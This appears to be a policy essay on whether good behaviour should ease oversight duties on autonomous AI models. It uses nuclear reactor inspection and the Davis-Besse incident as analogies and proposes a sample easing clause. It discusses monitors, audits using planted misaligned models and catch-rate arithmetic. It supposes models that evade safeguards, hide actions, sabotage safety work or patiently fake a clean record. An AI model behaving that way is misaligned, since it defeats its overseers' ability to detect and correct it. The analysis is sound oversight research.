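The absence of catastrophes can't justify ending such a duty. The case for ending it has to rest on evidence from smaller violations or tests, or on other safeguards that would still work. But people could also use the calculation to defend almost any precaution. If a developer can't rule out a 1 in 20,000 risk, that doesn't show that the risk is that high, or that the duty would remove it.

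Easing duties for a good record would also give developers more reason to hide incidents. There are no good figures for how often AI companies do this, and any figures would miss successful concealment. Penalties can be small compared with the rewards. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that in its 2003 financial year the NRC proposed fines totalling $120,000 against two nuclear plant owners for failing to give it complete and accurate information. An AI developer could save far more than that by keeping its lighter duties.

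A developer could also end up training its model to pass the tests without intending to cheat. Suppose a model is misaligned, its developer retrains it after every failed audit, and the retraining never fixes the problem. If each version has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

A reviewer who saw only the final result would be badly misled. Reviewers therefore need to know about every failed attempt.

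### Nuclear inspections and the baseline

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has used since 2000, inspectors pay more attention to a plant when its performance drops and less when it recovers. Every quarter, the NRC rates each reactor using inspectors' findings and figures the owner reports, such as how much cooling water is leaking. It colours each result green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst.

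The colours determine which of five columns a reactor goes into, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024) by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. Reactors in column 1 get only the baseline inspections. Those in columns 2 and 3 get extra scrutiny from the NRC's regional office, and the wider agency steps in for columns 4 and 5. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the 95 reactors in column 1 for 2025 and the other five in column 2.

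The NRC's inspection manual describes baseline inspections as the minimum for every power reactor, so good results don't exempt a plant from them. RadWaste Monitor reports that the industry once asked for a 20% cut in baseline inspection hours overall, and at least 25% for better-performing plants. A trade group suggested that these could be plants with only green results for the previous 12 months.

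In March 2026, the NRC lowered its minimum level of inspection. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports a 38% cut in baseline inspection hours, which would reduce a typical site's annual total from 2,012 hours to about 1,250. Every plant will keep at least two resident inspectors.

The main evidence for the cut came from the whole fleet of reactors. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reported three trends:

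- The yearly number of accident precursors, events that could have led to damage to a reactor core, had fallen by about 60% in 25 years.
- Sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 had averaged about half their level in the system's first five years.
- Findings worse than green had averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in the years before.

As with aircraft engines, regulators learn much more from counting these smaller failures than from the absence of disasters. The evidence is imperfect because some of the drop in bad findings came from changes in how the NRC rated security problems. Congress and the president had also told the agency to reduce the burden on industry, so safety was not the only reason for the cut.

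*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo recording the NRC's decision, allows staff to adjust inspections again if safety performance declines significantly, but does not say how large a decline that means. Staff must also assess the combined effect of this and other rule changes, with a target date of December 2028. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) sent a letter questioning whether the NRC had properly evaluated the combined effects of its reforms on safety and security.

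An AI regulator could use both parts of this system. One model's good record could reduce its duties towards a minimum that applies to every model past the trigger. Only evidence from many models, over a much longer period, would be a reason to lower the minimum.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had only green ratings from the start of the new system in April 2000 until March 2002. That month, workers inspecting the reactor during a shutdown found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head, a steel cap about six inches thick.

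Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the steel. Only a thin stainless lining remained, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the reactor's core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the cap would have held for another 2 to 13 months.

The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although GAO describes plenty of signs:

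- Unexplained leakage had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. After a repair in 1999, it settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons.
- Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers around the reactor before 1998. They then cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Boric acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times.
- In 2000, an employee said he had shown an NRC inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the cap.

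Inspectors did not realise what the signs meant. The leak rate had risen to several times its old level but was still well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so it did not look urgent. After April 2000, inspection reports could cover only issues of more than minor significance, and they no longer mentioned the leak.

The plant's good reputation made this worse. The NRC considered its owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so the plant got fewer inspections and less discussion at regional meetings. The regional office was short of staff and busy with plants that seemed to have bigger problems. These priorities made sense if the ratings were right. Under the industry's later proposal, the ratings Davis-Besse held while acid was eating through the steel would have qualified it for a further cut in inspections.

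The discovery began in 2001, when workers at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found serious cracks in similar tubes. The NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned shutdown at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut down FirstEnergy's plant sooner, but compromised on mid-February. It had ordered a working plant to shut down only once in its 28-year history. GAO found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was above the level the agency normally accepted, and was probably still too low.

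The shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the agency also fined the company more than $5 million and continued extra inspections until 2009. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that Davis-Besse's ratings were all green even in the quarter when it closed. In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* (2014), he still preferred the rating system to its predecessor, which rated plants only every 18 to 24 months.

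An AI regulator could draw three lessons from Davis-Besse. A sharp rise in small violations should matter even if the total is still under the limit. A serious fault in one company's model should prompt checks on similar models elsewhere, as the cracks at Oconee prompted checks on similar reactors. Full duties should return automatically, because officials may hesitate to order an expensive shutdown on uncertain evidence.

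The 2026 reforms could recreate one of the old problems. Weaver expects fewer minor findings to appear in public inspection reports, although plants must still fix every violation. He does not think this will make oversight less effective. At least one NRC staff member formally disagreed with the change in screening, but the agency did not publish the objection.

### Which duties could ease?

The duties attached to autonomy triggers do different jobs, and good behaviour affects only some of them.

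| Duty | Does good behaviour weaken the reason for it? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the weights | No, because a thief could retrain the model | Keep |
| Protection against misuse | Only slightly | Keep |
| Logging and incident reporting | No, because they produce the record of behaviour | Keep |
| Automated monitoring | Partly, but it also shows whether good behaviour continues | Keep |
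| Human approval of important actions | Yes | Ease in steps |
| Staged access and waiting periods | Yes | Ease in steps |

A good international agreement could justify lighter security, even though a good alignment test could not. Anthropic recommends protecting the weights of a model past its automated-research threshold against the strongest plausible attackers, but it would not count a rival developer among them if that rival were bound by credible safety rules, which an agreement could supply.

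The nuclear case is a partial counterexample to keeping security fixed. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC also cut the resources it spends on security inspections by about half. But inspecting security less often is different from lowering the security requirements. If an AI developer had kept its weights safe through years of attempted break-ins, a regulator might reasonably inspect its security less often. That would reward the developer's security record, not its model's behavior.

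Human approval, staged access and waiting periods are different because they are substitutes for trust in the model. A developer that doesn't know how a model will handle payroll records can have a person approve each change, let ten customers try it before ten thousand, or wait a month for problems to appear. As the developer learns how the model behaves, it needs these precautions less. They also have a serious drawback, which is that they slow a fast model to the speed of people.

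Even so, human approval shouldn't fall to zero. A person who checks a random sample of the model's actions may catch something the automated monitor missed, and these checks also help show how good the monitor is.

### A sample easing clause

The clause below is an illustration, with numbers I chose to show how its parts fit together. No regulator or company has adopted them. A "serious violation" is an attempt to get around a safeguard, hide an action or sabotage safety work. A "high-stakes task" is one that gives the model a real opportunity to do serious harm, such as editing the code that trains its successor.

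1. **What eases.** People must approve a random 25% of the model's high-stakes actions, instead of all of them. The developer may also give new customers access without the usual 60-day wait. Every other duty stays.
2. **Exposure.** The model has completed at least 3.75 million runs of real work under full duties, over at least six months and across at least 300 kinds of work. At least 37,500 of the runs were high-stakes tasks. Nobody has found a serious violation, and the developer has explained and fixed every minor one. The monitor has caught at least 80% of planted violations.
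3. **Independent review.** The regulator chooses a reviewer with no financial interest in the developer. The reviewer checks a random sample of the raw logs, then secretly trains 30 versions of the model to misbehave in different ways. The alignment audit must catch all 30, and the real model must pass it. The developer must disclose every audit that this model or an earlier version of it has failed.
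4. **Permitted changes.** Any further training ends the easing. If the developer adds a new tool or kind of access, people must again approve every high-stakes action that uses it, until the model has completed 3,750 such tasks without a serious violation.
5. **Expiry.** The easing ends after six months unless the reviewer renews it on new evidence.
6. **Reinstatement.** Full duties return within 24 hours, without a new decision by the regulator, after any serious violation. They also return if the monitor's catch rate falls below 80% or the rate of minor violations doubles. If another developer reports a serious fault in a similar model, they return until the reviewer has checked for it. A developer that conceals a violation cannot apply again for two years.

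The clause tolerates minor violations that the developer has explained, much as the ETOPS rules tolerated engine shutdowns. It also follows some of Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company and should know how tests can mislead. The main difference is that Anthropic selects its own reviewers, with the approval of its trust.

The exposure numbers come from the rule of three, adjusted for violations that the monitor misses. If the monitor catches 80% of violations, a clean record over 37,500 high-stakes tasks gives an upper bound of 1 attempted violation in 10,000 such tasks. By the same rule, an audit that catches all 30 planted models probably misses fewer than 10% of models of that kind. Some current audits would fail, including the automated one that caught 7 out of 10 in Anthropic's exercise, so a developer might have to improve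 its audits before it could use the clause.

Easing the duties has a drawback even for a model that meets every condition. Suppose people catch 90% of the violations they review, the monitor catches 80% of all violations, and the two make mistakes independently.

| | People approve every high-stakes action | People approve 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations that nobody catches | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | 0.2 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.9) = 15.5% |
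| Uncaught violations, at the upper bound | 1 in 500,000 tasks | About 1 in 65,000 tasks |
| At 208 high-stakes tasks a day | 1 every 6.6 years | 1 every 10 months |

The worst case consistent with the record therefore becomes almost eight times worse. That may be acceptable if an uncaught violation would usually be something staff could later correct, such as a faked test result. But if a single uncaught violation could be catastrophic, the increase would be unacceptable, and people should still have to approve every action of that kind.

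### Two invented models

Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, have crossed the same autonomy trigger. Alder has a spotless record in a narrow set of tests, while Birch has done much more varied work and has sometimes made mistakes.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 5 million test runs in three weeks | 12 million runs of real work in eight months |
| Variety | 40 coding tasks | 400 kinds of work |
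| High-stakes tasks in real use | None | 90,000 |
| Serious violations found | 0 | 0 |
| Minor violations found | 0 | 212, all explained and fixed |
| Planted violations caught by the monitor | 95% | 84% |
| Planted models caught by the audit | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Result | Full duties stay | Human approval falls to 25% |

Alder's 5 million runs cover so few tasks that they may provide only as much evidence as 40 independent trials, which would leave an upper bound of about 7% on its failure rate. Its lack of minor violations is also weak evidence in its favor, because none of the tests gave it a real opportunity to do harm. The developer can still release Alder under full duties and start building a useful record.

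Birch's record gives an upper bound of about 1 serious violation in 25,000 high-stakes tasks. The reviewer can also see from its 212 minor violations what went wrong and whether the fixes worked.

Three months later, Birch's developer connects it to the controls for the company's security system. People must now approve every important action it takes there, while its other work stays under the lighter rule. If the developer retrains Birch to write better code, the lighter rule no longer applies to any of its work.

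A supporter of fixed duties would object to the decision on Birch. A patient, misaligned model might produce exactly the same record, and the 30 planted models may not resemble one that has learned on its own to hide. Birch might also behave differently if it were offered something much more valuable than anything in those 90,000 tasks. More runs of the same kind would do little to answer this objection. The best reply is that the monitor and the random checks remain in place, but those might fail too.

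Supporters of earned easing would find the clause too strict. Reaching 3.75 million runs in six months takes about 21,000 a day, which a small company might never manage. By the time a model qualifies, its developer may have a replacement ready, and that model would have to start again. Even after Birch had behaved well for years, its developer would still pay for all its security and monitoring. Supporters might accept a lower minimum for human approval, or let a successor start with some credit if the reviewer confirmed that its training was very similar.

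Even people who favour selective easing might think the clause eases too much. Human approval catches people who misuse a model as well as models that misbehave, and Birch's record is little evidence of how its future customers will behave. Supporters of selective easing could limit it to work where misuse would do little damage, and keep full approval for tasks such as designing viruses or testing attacks on computer networks.
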